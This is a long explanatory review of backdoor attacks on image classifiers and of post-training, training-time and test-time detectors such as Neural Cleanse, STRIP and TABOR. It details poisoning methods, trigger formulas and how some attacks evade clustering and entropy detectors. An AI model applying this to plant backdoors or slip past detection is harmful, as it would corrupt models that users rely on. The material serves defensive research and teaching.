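# Backdoor detectors and what they assume about the trigger: patches, small perturbations and attacks with no trigger

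## What is a backdoor trigger, and in what forms can it enter an input?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen or marked. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. The mark that sets off the behaviour is the trigger, which many papers call the backdoor pattern. Researchers have planted backdoors in models for speech, text and video, but most work on detecting them concerns image classifiers, and the field's vocabulary comes from there.

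An image classifier takes an image, represented as an array of pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the decision rule, and it is hard to read from the trained parameters, so users normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on images kept out of training.

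### The stop sign with a sticker

That habit leaves a gap that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out to exploit in *BadNets*. They considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads one already trained, and accepts it if it does well on the held-out images. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this test but give the wrong answer when the trigger is present.

The best-known demonstration by Gu and his co-authors used a traffic sign detector and a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and included them in the training set. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On images without the square, its average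 accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The averages slightly understate the attack's effect on some classes. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square sticker and to 76.3% with the bomb sticker. A user who checked each class and knew what accuracy to expect from a network without a backdoor might have become suspicious. But in the same paper's experiments with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, which is too small a change for a test on clean images to catch reliably.

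Adding mislabelled examples in this way is called training-set poisoning, and it is the usual way to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks one or more source classes, whose images he wants the network to misread (stop signs), and a target class, the label he wants it to give them (speed limits). *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes one-to-one attacks, which have a single source and a single target, from all-to-one attacks, in which every class except the target is a source, and all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a source and the attacker chooses a target for each. Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger made their network read each digit as the next one up.

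Papers report three numbers for almost every attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, and it can be very low. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images to the training set. Its face recognition data held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding 57 images of faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses, all labelled as the same person, gave an attack success rate of more than 90%. Those images are only about one in ten thousand of the whole set, but they are a noticeable share of that person's class,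 because the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average.

### Patches, additions and blends

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) measures the strength of a backdoor attack by the poisoned fraction and by how strongly the trigger stands out from the image, and warns that a stronger attack may also be easier to detect. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that the network learns easily but that people overlook, both when checking the training images and when looking at an input later. How to achieve both depends on the embedding function, which puts the trigger into an image. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the three common embedding functions, where x is the clean image and x' is the same image with the trigger in it.

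A patch trigger replaces the pixels of a small region:

x' = (1−m)⊙x + m⊙u

Here u is an image that contains the trigger, m is a mask with a 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula takes the pixels covered by the trigger from u and leaves the rest of the original image unchanged. The attacker keeps the trigger's area (the number of ones in m) small but can use any colours within it.

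An additive perturbation leaves every original pixel in place and adds something to it:

x' = clip(x+v)

The array v holds the amount, positive or negative, to add to each pixel. The clip operation keeps each result within the range a pixel can take, such as 0 to 255. In this case the attacker keeps v small, usually as measured by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) notes that the attacker can do this with a global pattern, which changes a great many pixels by a tiny amount each, or a local one, which changes a few pixels by a moderate amount.

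A blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image as if it were printed on a transparency:

x' = (1−αm)⊙x + αm⊙u

The symbols m and u mean what they did for the patch, except that the mask may now cover the whole image. The new symbol α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how opaque the pattern is. The attacker keeps α close to 0 so that the original shows through. At α = 1 the formula becomes the one for a patch. Chen and his co-authors introduced this form with a cartoon of Hello Kitty laid over photographs of faces, and 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 80%. They also found that an attacker can poison the training set with a faint pattern, in case somebody checks the images, and then use a higher α at test time to raise the success rate.

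Subtracting x from both sides of each formula gives the change that the trigger makes, and it matters for detection whether that change depends on the image. The additive trigger changes every image by the same array v, apart from clipping. The patch changes it by m⊙(u−x) and the blend by αm⊙(u−x), which both depend on the original image x. For example, a white square changes a dark wall much more than a white one. A single fixed trigger can therefore produce a different change in every image, as Li and colleagues point out for patches in their 2024 paper.

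The triggers in experiments are often tiny. Wang and her co-authors tested their detector on the five triggers below. The sizes listed are the ones they used for images of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Name | Embedding function | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| chessboard | additive | raises every second pixel by 3/255 in all colour channels |
| 1-pixel | additive | raises one pixel by 75/255 in all colour channels |
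| BadNet | patch | replaces a 3×3 square with random noise |
| unicolor | patch | replaces a 3×3 square with a single colour |
| blend | blended | mixes a noisy 3×3 square into the image at α = 0.2 |

A 3×3 square covers nine pixels out of 1,024, less than 1% of the picture.

Some triggers are plainly visible but go unnoticed because they suit the scene, such as a pair of glasses on a face or a bird in the sky. In an example from *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), the attacker adds a tennis ball to a photograph of a chihuahua and labels the photograph as an Abyssinian. The object's position also matters. When the attacker always put the object in the same corner of the training images, moving it by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack.

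### Triggers that fit none of the three formulas

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) argues that people notice triggers because the attacker adds foreign content to the image. Its attack instead bends the image slightly. For each point in the new image, a warping field gives the nearby point in the original from which to take the colour. To make the field, the attacker places a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the paper's experiments), gives each grid point a small random shift, and interpolates the shifts smoothly between the points. The attacker generates this field once and uses it for every image, keeping the shifts small and the field smooth so that straight lines do not visibly buckle.

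Nguyen and Tran then asked people to tell doctored images from genuine ones. The testers misjudged 28.0% of all images when the trigger was a warp, compared with 7.4% for patches and 5.7% for blends. They took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine. Warping clearly helps the attacker, but people still recognised most of the warped images, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the trigger as imperceptible.

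A warp is the same for every image, even if its effect on the pixels differs. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gave each image a different trigger. They borrowed a technique from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. One network, the encoder, takes an image and a short string of text and returns the image with the string hidden in it as faint noise. A second network, the decoder, learns to recover the string. The two are trained together, with a penalty on the encoder for any visible difference, and the resulting noise is different for each image. The attacker runs some of the training images through the encoder with a fixed string and gives them the target label. A classifier trained on them learns to connect the hidden string with that label. In their experiments the poisoning rate was 10%, far above what Chen's sunglasses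 needed.

An attacker can embed a trigger in a digital image with any mathematical operation, so the possible forms cannot all be listed. Li and colleagues (2024) call the number of possible embedding functions uncountable.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can act during training, after training, or when an input arrives, and has different material to work with at each stage.

During training, the defender has the training set, including any poisoned images, and can train on it. A common method is to train a network on the suspect data and examine its internal features class by class. Poisoned images tend to form a separate cluster inside the target class, so the defender removes them and retrains. Other methods train only on examples that look trustworthy, or change the training procedure so that a few odd examples have less influence.

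At test time, the defender has the trained model and an input that may contain the trigger. The defender can overlay many ordinary images on the input, one at a time, and compare the model's predictions. The predictions vary widely if the input is clean, but a strong trigger keeps causing the model to predict the target class. Xiang and colleagues knew of no test-time defences when they wrote their paper, but Wang and colleagues listed several three years later.

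After training, the defender has the finished model and usually a small, independently collected set of clean samples, which are correctly labelled images without a trigger. For a classifier of dog breeds, these could come from a database that the trainer never used. They are enough to test the model but far too few to train a replacement. The defender has no training set, no honestly trained model for comparison and no inputs that carry the attacker's real trigger, and he does not know whether there was an attack. Xiang and colleagues give as examples the user of an app that contains a classifier and an organisation that has lost the training data for an old system. If such a defender finds a backdoor, he can discard the model or try to repair it.

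Post-training detection means deciding whether an already trained model has a backdoor. Wang and co-authors sort these detectors by the type of trigger they assume. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is designed for patches and searches for a class to which the model assigns images of other classes when an unusually small patch is added. The detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis is designed for imperceptible perturbations. It searches for a pair of classes where applying the same unusually small change to every image makes the model classify most images of one class as the other. CLEAR, published in 2021, is designed for no-trigger attacks, in which the attacker adds no pattern at test time and the model misclassifies particular unmodified inputs. MM-BD, Wang and co-authors' own method, assumes no particular type of trigger and searches for a class whose logit can exceed all the others by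 an abnormal amount.

A type-specific detector is built for one or a few embedding functions, while a type-agnostic detector assumes none in particular. The paper that draws this distinction gives it only a few lines and argues for type-agnostic detectors, and the distinction is less clear than it suggests. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, which shares three authors with the MM-BD paper, describes Neural Cleanse as a detector for blended triggers, with patches as a special case. A type-agnostic detector may also make other assumptions about the attack. Wang and her co-authors present their statistic as a sign of a backdoor only when the attack success rate is high enough.

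## Why does a defender without trigger samples need an assumption?

A defender can have trigger samples without knowing which of its inputs they are. A company that trains a classifier on scraped images may have the attacker's poisoned images in its training set. A company that runs a backdoored classifier receives an image with the trigger each time the attacker uses the backdoor. Both companies can look for inputs that the model processes differently from the rest, whether the trigger is a sticker, a faint pattern or a warp. The post-training defender has no trigger samples, so it must assume something about the trigger.

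### Poisoned images in the training set

A stop sign with a yellow square on it still looks like a stop sign, and only the square accounts for its speed-limit label. A network that fits the label therefore has to respond strongly to the square. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this response to find the poisoned images. They work with the network's features, the numbers that a late layer computes from an image before the network produces its logits. The method has five steps:

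1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector of every image with that label and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them).
4. Score each image by the square of its centred vector's component along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from every class and train a new network on the rest.

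The defender needs a rough upper bound on the number of poisoned images a class could contain, because he removes one and a half times that number of images.

The reason for choosing v lies in the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary in every direction. Suppose that a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the poisoned and the clean images. The covariance of the whole class is then

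Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms describe the ordinary variation inside each group. The last term adds variation only along Δ, and if it is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned images get the high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate reliably when ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart if one image in twenty is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if one in a hundred is. They did not optimize the constant, so the method may work with a smaller gap, but rarer poison has to stand out more.

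They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L. One attack used 500 poisoned images aimed at the class "cat" and succeeded 92.0% of the time. The method removed all 500, and the success rate after retraining was zero. The worst of the main results came from an attack with 250 poisoned images, where the method missed 57. The network had also learned that backdoor least well, with a success rate of 74.2%. After retraining, the rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean images. The method is wasteful, since with a bound of 250 it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, but accuracy on clean images still stayed between 92% and 93%.

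In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two groups directly. (This is not the Chen who made the sunglasses attack.) They take the outputs of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per image, and split each class in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. On handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the split put 99.97% of images on the correct side. When they applied the same procedure to the raw pixels, the figure was only 58.6%. Tran and colleagues also found that their method failed on raw images, so both methods depend on the network to amplify the trigger.

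K-means returns two clusters whether or not there was an attack, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. Their relative size is a poor guide, since a clean class of digits split 30 to 70 and a poisoned class of warning signs split 29 to 71. A standard measure of how well two clusters fit the data was also 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed images. Of the images removed from the warning-sign class, the new network assigned 99% to a source class and 1% to the class on their label.

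Chen and colleagues also poisoned a set of film reviews by adding the word "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelling them negative. Activation Clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the genuine ones without error. The added word is very different from a sticker on a sign, but neither Activation Clustering nor Spectral Signatures uses the embedding function. Researchers have since applied Spectral Signatures to models of program code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) is an attempt to tune it for them.

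### When the features overlap

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that among images with the same label, the poisoned and clean ones form distinct groups in the model's internal, or latent, features. Chen and his co-authors thought this separation would be hard to avoid, because an attacker who only supplies data would have to make poisoned images produce features like those of the target class without knowing how the victim will train the network.

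*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. To test Spectral Signatures against it, the researchers gave the defence the 800 images of the poisoned class, 100 of them poisoned, and had it flag 135. For most pairs of source and target class it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case almost half. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer than ordinary images to the centre of the class along the direction that the method measures.

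Faint triggers can also weaken the separation. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where poisoned images do not separate well from benign ones. Tran and his co-authors removed most of the poison from single-pixel attacks on the same dataset, so the result evidently depends on the network and the method as well as the trigger. Wang and colleagues mention another attack, based on the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), that its designers aimed specifically at clustering defences. They add that most such advanced attacks require strong capabilities, such as control of the training process.

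### A triggered image arrives

A defender who has only the finished model may still meet the trigger when somebody uses it. STRIP is the test-time method that overlays ordinary images on a suspect input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the input with N clean images, usually 100, and measure how uncertain the model's predictions are:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for the nth blend. The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of one prediction. It is zero when the model gives all the probability to one class and about 3.3 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes. H is high for blends of a clean input and close to zero for blends of an input with a strong trigger.

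The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, by computing H for many of them, fitting a normal distribution, and picking the value below which, for example, 1% of clean inputs should fall. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean inputs had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. Gao and colleagues then tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each attack. It missed no triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 or on a set of German traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger it missed 1.85%, although Gao and colleagues claim a miss rate below 1% at this setting. STRIP also caught every input with a 70% transparent Hello Kitty over the whole picture, without any information about the type of trigger.

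STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever the rest of the image contains. Gao and his co-authors trained a backdoor that worked on seven source classes but mostly failed on the others. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still differed, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to use the difference, and Gao and his co-authors concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such attacks. Wang and her co-authors write that sample-specific triggers can also evade defences of this kind.

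Independent results are much worse. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, ran STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-18, and three triggers: a chessboard perturbation, a single pixel and a white square. STRIP caught between 0.1% and 15.6% of triggered images while wrongly flagging about 5% to 6% of clean ones. In half of these attacks every class except the target was a source, so source-specific triggers cannot explain the failure. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they acknowledge that STRIP does better in the settings its designers chose. They also blended the two images at equal weight, which halves the trigger's contrast and may have made STRIP miss some triggered images.

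Li and colleagues' own detector caught at least 94% of triggered images in every attack and flagged no clean ones. It compares an input's features with those of clean images that carry a trigger estimated by a post-training detector. Li and colleagues knew which post-training detector to use because they had planted the triggers themselves. They used one for additive perturbations on the chessboard trigger and one for patches on the other two.

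*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses Gram matrices to detect backdoors. A Gram matrix contains the product of every pair of features, so it shows both how active each feature is and which features are active together. The method doesn't need a formula for the trigger, but it assumes that triggered inputs produce unusual combinations of features. If an attacker could make those combinations look ordinary, the method would lose its signal, much as Spectral Signatures does when the averages of the two groups move closer together.

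### Ten captured images

Sometimes a defender catches an attack on one model and wants to protect others. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this situation, modelled on the forensic work that follows a cyberattack. The analyst has the backdoored model, ten images that carry its trigger and 100 clean images. To separate each triggered image into a clean picture and a trigger, the program starts with a rough guess at the trigger, removes it, and passes the remainder through a generative network that produces realistic pictures. Comparing the output with the triggered image gives a better guess, and the cycle repeats.

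The split must produce a picture that the model assigns to its source class and a trigger that makes the model assign other clean images to the target class. Together, the two must reproduce the captured image.

To remove a trigger, the program needs a formula for how the attacker inserted it, and Cheng and colleagues supply two. The first is the mask formula for patches and blends. The second, which can approximate colour filters and small warps, computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the 3×3 block around the original pixel, plus a constant. The program tries both and keeps the one that works better. It then groups similar triggers and records the usual range of their sizes, positions and other properties. Each group yields a scanner that searches new models for a trigger within those ranges and needs no trigger samples itself. For example, 20 models with polygon-shaped patches yielded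 a scanner that penalises any patch outside the range of about 1,030 to 1,600 pixels (2% to 3% of a 224-by-224 image).

Cheng and his co-authors tested the scanners on five kinds of trigger, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. The scanners judged 88% to 98% of the models correctly. Pasting the recovered triggers onto images and checking for misclassification was correct for only 55% to 83%, because the triggers differed from model to model even within one kind. The captured images were useful mainly because they revealed the type of trigger.

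That knowledge did not carry over to other types. On 20 models with a WaNet warp, the scanner built from patches found none of the backdoors and the scanner built from colour filters found two. The scanner built from captured WaNet images found 18.

### Searching without samples

A defender without captured trigger images can still use the model to search for the trigger. For each class t, he looks for a single pattern that makes the model assign most of his clean images to t when he applies it to them. The attacker's trigger is such a pattern for the target class if it works on enough source classes. This search is called trigger inversion, and *Neural Cleanse* is the best-known detector that uses it.

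Such a search is useless if the pattern can be anything. With a patch, the defender could let the mask cover the whole image and use a photograph of a cat as the pattern. Every input would then become that photograph, and any competent model would classify it as a cat. The defender could do the same for each class, so every class would look like the target of a backdoor, even in a model that nobody had attacked. Additive patterns have the same problem. After clipping, adding 255 to any pixel value gives 255 and subtracting 255 gives 0, so a large enough perturbation can replace any image with a crude picture.

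A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model misclassify most of the images it is added to, and ordinary models have them without any attack. Even if whole pictures are ruled out, a flexible search tends to find such perturbations, or natural features of class t, before it finds the trigger. Cheng and his co-authors attribute this to the search moving in small steps that each make class t more likely. Genuine images of t occupy a large region of the space of possible images and triggered images a small, isolated one, so the steps usually lead to the large region.

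Their experiments also show that a more flexible search finds patterns that work on more images, even in clean models. They ran ABS, an existing scanner based on trigger inversion, on CIFAR-10 models with WaNet's warp and two other triggers that alter the whole image. In the backdoored models, the patterns ABS found worked on only 31% to 53% of images on average, too few to reveal most of the backdoors. With the more flexible formula from the forensic tool, that figure rose to 94% to 96%. In clean models, it rose from 18% to 30% before the change to 74% to 80% after it. The scanner reports a backdoor at 88%, so it still classified more than 90% of the models correctly, but with much less room for error. If the search could replace the whole image, both figures would reach 100%.

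The usual remedy is to penalise large patterns. For each class t, the defender minimises

loss(t) + λ · size(pattern)

The loss is low when the pattern sends most images to t, and λ sets the penalty on the pattern's size. The search returns roughly the smallest pattern that works for each class. In a clean model, this pattern has to outweigh the real object in the image, so it is fairly large for every class. In a backdoored model, the attacker has trained the network to respond to a small pattern by predicting the target class, so the pattern found for that class is noticeably smaller than the others.

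It does so only if the attacker's trigger is small by the defender's measure of size. The table gives two measures of size for three triggers on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Wang and her co-authors used the first two triggers.

| Trigger | Pixels changed, of 1,024 | Euclidean norm of the change |
|---|---|---|
| chessboard, 3/255 on every second pixel | 512 | 0.46 |
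| one pixel raised by 75/255 | 1 | 0.51 |
| white 3×3 square on a black background | 9 | 5.2 |

The white square covers a tiny area, while the chessboard covers half the image but has a Euclidean norm about eleven times smaller. A defender who penalises area is therefore looking for patches, and one who penalises the norm is looking for faint perturbations, whether or not they think of this as an assumption. The single pixel is small by both measures. A warp can be small by neither, because it moves edges all over the picture, and it looks small only when the defender measures how far each point has moved.

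Even a well-chosen measure can mislead, because some clean models have small patterns that act like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies these patterns, reports that Activation Clustering could not distinguish image sets that included them from entirely clean sets.

Some detectors replace the search for a trigger with a trained classifier. The defender trains many small networks, plants backdoors in some of them, and then trains the classifier to recognize which ones have backdoors. He has to choose which triggers to plant, and Wang et al. warn that the detector may fail on any type he left out.

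## How do detectors find a small patch?

A patch detector looks for a class that the model will assign to almost any image once a small patch is added. *Neural Cleanse* showed in 2019 how to do this using only the model and some clean samples. But the method was slow on models with many classes, and it sometimes flagged harmless patterns as triggers or missed triggers that worked on only one source class. Over the next two years, other researchers built detectors to address these problems.

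### A mask for every class

Neural Cleanse carries out trigger inversion with the formula for a patch. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern u that make the model assign clean images of the other classes to t. An attacker's mask contains only zeros and ones. The search allows every value in between, because it improves the mask in small steps and cannot jump from 0 to 1. (This is why Li and colleagues could describe Neural Cleanse as a detector for blended triggers.) For each class, it minimises

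Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images, and f(x') is the model's output for an image with the pattern in it. The cross-entropy loss ℓ is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to t. The penalty ‖m‖₁ is the mask's L1 norm, the sum of its entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, the norm is the number of pixels the patch covers, so a 4×4 sticker has a norm of 16 whatever its colours.

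The search returns a larger mask than necessary if λ is too small, and shrinks the mask until the pattern stops working if λ is too large. *Neural Cleanse* therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the images to t. The patterns for all classes then work about equally well, so the defender can compare the masks by size alone.

In a backdoored model, the smallest mask for the target class can be no larger than the attacker's mask, which already works, while clean classes have no such limit. This reasoning holds only if the trigger works on nearly all images of every other class and the search finds the smallest mask. An attacker can deliberately design a trigger that fails the first condition, and the search can get stuck on a larger mask.

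### How small is abnormally small?

The defender now has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is suspicious. Neural Cleanse uses a test based on the median absolute deviation. Suppose that a ten-class model gives masks of 9, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72, 75 and 80. (These numbers are invented.) The test has four steps:

1. Find the median size, which is 67, halfway between 66 and 68.
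2. Find each mask's distance from 67: 58, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 5.
3. Multiply 5 by 1.4826 to get 7.41. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, this number estimates their standard deviation.
4. Divide each distance by 7.41. The smallest mask scores 58/7.41 = 7.8.

*Neural Cleanse* calls this score the anomaly index and flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2. The mask of size 9 scores far above 2, while the next smallest, of size 60, scores 0.9.

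The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the smallest mask pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation. Here they are 62.7 and 19.8, so the smallest mask would score 2.7. A median hardly moves because of one extreme value, but it can move because of many. If the attacker had planted triggers for five of the ten classes, giving masks of 9 to 13, and the other five classes had the largest masks on the list, the median distance would rise to 30 and the smallest mask would score 0.7.

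The test can also flag a clean class. If the smallest mask were 50 instead of 9, it would score 2.3, and the detector would report a backdoor because one mask was a quarter smaller than the median. The threshold of 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence for a single class, but the detector tests every class. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each clean class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean. The chance of a false alarm would then be about 20% for a clean model with ten classes and more than 60% for one with 43. These figures are rough, since real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution.

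### The first results, and the limits its designers found

Neural Cleanse tested its detector on six backdoored models. Four were poisoned for the paper with a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack. In that attack, the attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons, then retrains the network, without the original training data, to link those neurons to the target class.

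| Model | Classes | Pixels in the attacker's patch | Size of the recovered mask | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

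All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were below 2. The search used training images, which a post-training defender does not have, but *Neural Cleanse* classified the models the same way using half of the test images instead. The two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, so there were only five different clean models, too few to estimate a false positive rate.

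The recovered mask was always smaller than the attacker's patch. In the Trojan Attack models, it also appeared in a different part of the image and looked quite different from the real trigger. All the recovered patterns still set off the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images. The detector finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which may not look like the attacker's.

Chance can't fully explain the 23 clean classes flagged in the YouTube model. It would produce about 29 false flags, or 2.3% of 1,282 classes, but no class crossed the threshold in the clean version of the same model. The designers consider such mistakes harmless because the defender can repair every flagged class by pasting the recovered pattern onto some clean images, keeping their correct labels and training the model on them for one pass. This reduced the success rate of the real triggers to 6.7% or less,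 and repairing the wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The mistakes still matter to a defender who wants to know whether to trust the supplier.

Large patches defeat the outlier test. On traffic signs, *Neural Cleanse* stopped detecting the white square when it grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks, which tend to be larger in models with more classes. In the YouTube model, the detector still caught patches that covered 39% of the image, while for digits the limit was 18%. Planting several backdoors also weakens the test, because it compares each class's mask with the median. Detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, or more than three of the ten digit classes, were targets.

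The designers propose a separate search for every pair of source and target classes when a trigger works on only some source classes. They tried this on one such backdoor, in a digit model, and found it. But a model with ten classes has 90 such pairs, and a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000. Even one search per class took 5.2 hours for the YouTube model, at 14.6 seconds per class, and could take 17 days for the larger face models. The designers' shortcut stops every search after about ten iterations, then finishes only the searches for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones. It cut the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours and still found the target class.

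### Penalties for the wrong kind of mask

Other researchers got worse results from Neural Cleanse. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained 20 backdoored models on the German traffic signs and 20 on a 50-class part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They varied the patch's size, corner and shape (a square or the Firefox logo). Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, and it reported one in the clean traffic sign model. In its designers' tests, by contrast, it caught white squares of up to 14×14 pixels in models for the same signs. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) found on CIFAR-10 that the outcome depended heavily on λ, which may explain some of the difference.

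Guo and colleagues looked at the masks that had misled the detector. Some were very large or consisted of scattered dots. Some were compact but covered the sign itself, and others contained the real trigger along with a lot of surplus. TABOR, their detector, keeps the search of Neural Cleanse and adds a penalty for each fault:

- The size penalty covers both the mask and any colour that the pattern has outside the mask.
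- The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries. Away from the image's edge, a solid 4×4 square costs 16 and sixteen isolated pixels cost 64.
- To catch masks that cover the main object, the program blacks out the masked area and adds a penalty if the model no longer recognises the image's true class.
- To trim the surplus, the program shows the model the patch alone on a black background and adds a penalty if the model does not choose class t.

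TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the mask's size, its scatter and the model's accuracy. It measures accuracy on images with the pattern, on images with the masked area blacked out, and on the pattern alone. The median absolute deviation test is otherwise unchanged.

These additions make a narrower assumption about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, because a patch in the middle would probably hide what people look at. Xiang and colleagues counter that real triggers can be spread out or lie on the object itself, as the sunglasses and the sticker on the stop sign do. TABOR still assumes that the trigger works on every source class.

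Within these limits, the recovered patches matched the real ones better than those from Neural Cleanse did. When the trigger was an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, 58% of the Neural Cleanse mask lay inside the real patch, and the mask covered 58% of the patch. For TABOR, the figures were 95% and 98%. On ImageNet, TABOR often found only a fragment of the patch. Its mask for a 100×100 Firefox logo in the bottom left corner lay almost entirely inside the logo but covered 9% of it.

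Guo and colleagues write that, in all settings of the main experiment, TABOR correctly judged whether the model had a backdoor. In backdoored models it typically flagged some clean classes as well, which they call harmless because the model did have a backdoor. But the main experiment had only one clean model per dataset, so it provides very little evidence of how often TABOR would report a backdoor in a clean model.

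### Searching fewer classes

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) avoids a search for every class by starting from the neurons. The program gives the model clean images, artificially raises the output of one neuron at a time, and records how each class's score changes. A neuron is suspect if it strongly raises the score of one class regardless of the image. The program then searches for a patch that excites the suspect neurons, and reports a backdoor if the patch makes the model misclassify images as that class. Liu and colleagues report a detection rate above 90% in most of their tests, with only one clean image per class. The method also handles triggers that work only on images from one source class.

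ABS can save this time only if the stimulation picks out the right neurons. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, give an example where the ten most suspicious neurons went on to the patch search, but the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ABS, so this criticism does not come from a rival group. The group found the same weakness in the shortcut of Neural Cleanse, which drops the target class too early when, as sometimes happens, that class has one of the larger masks after the first few steps.

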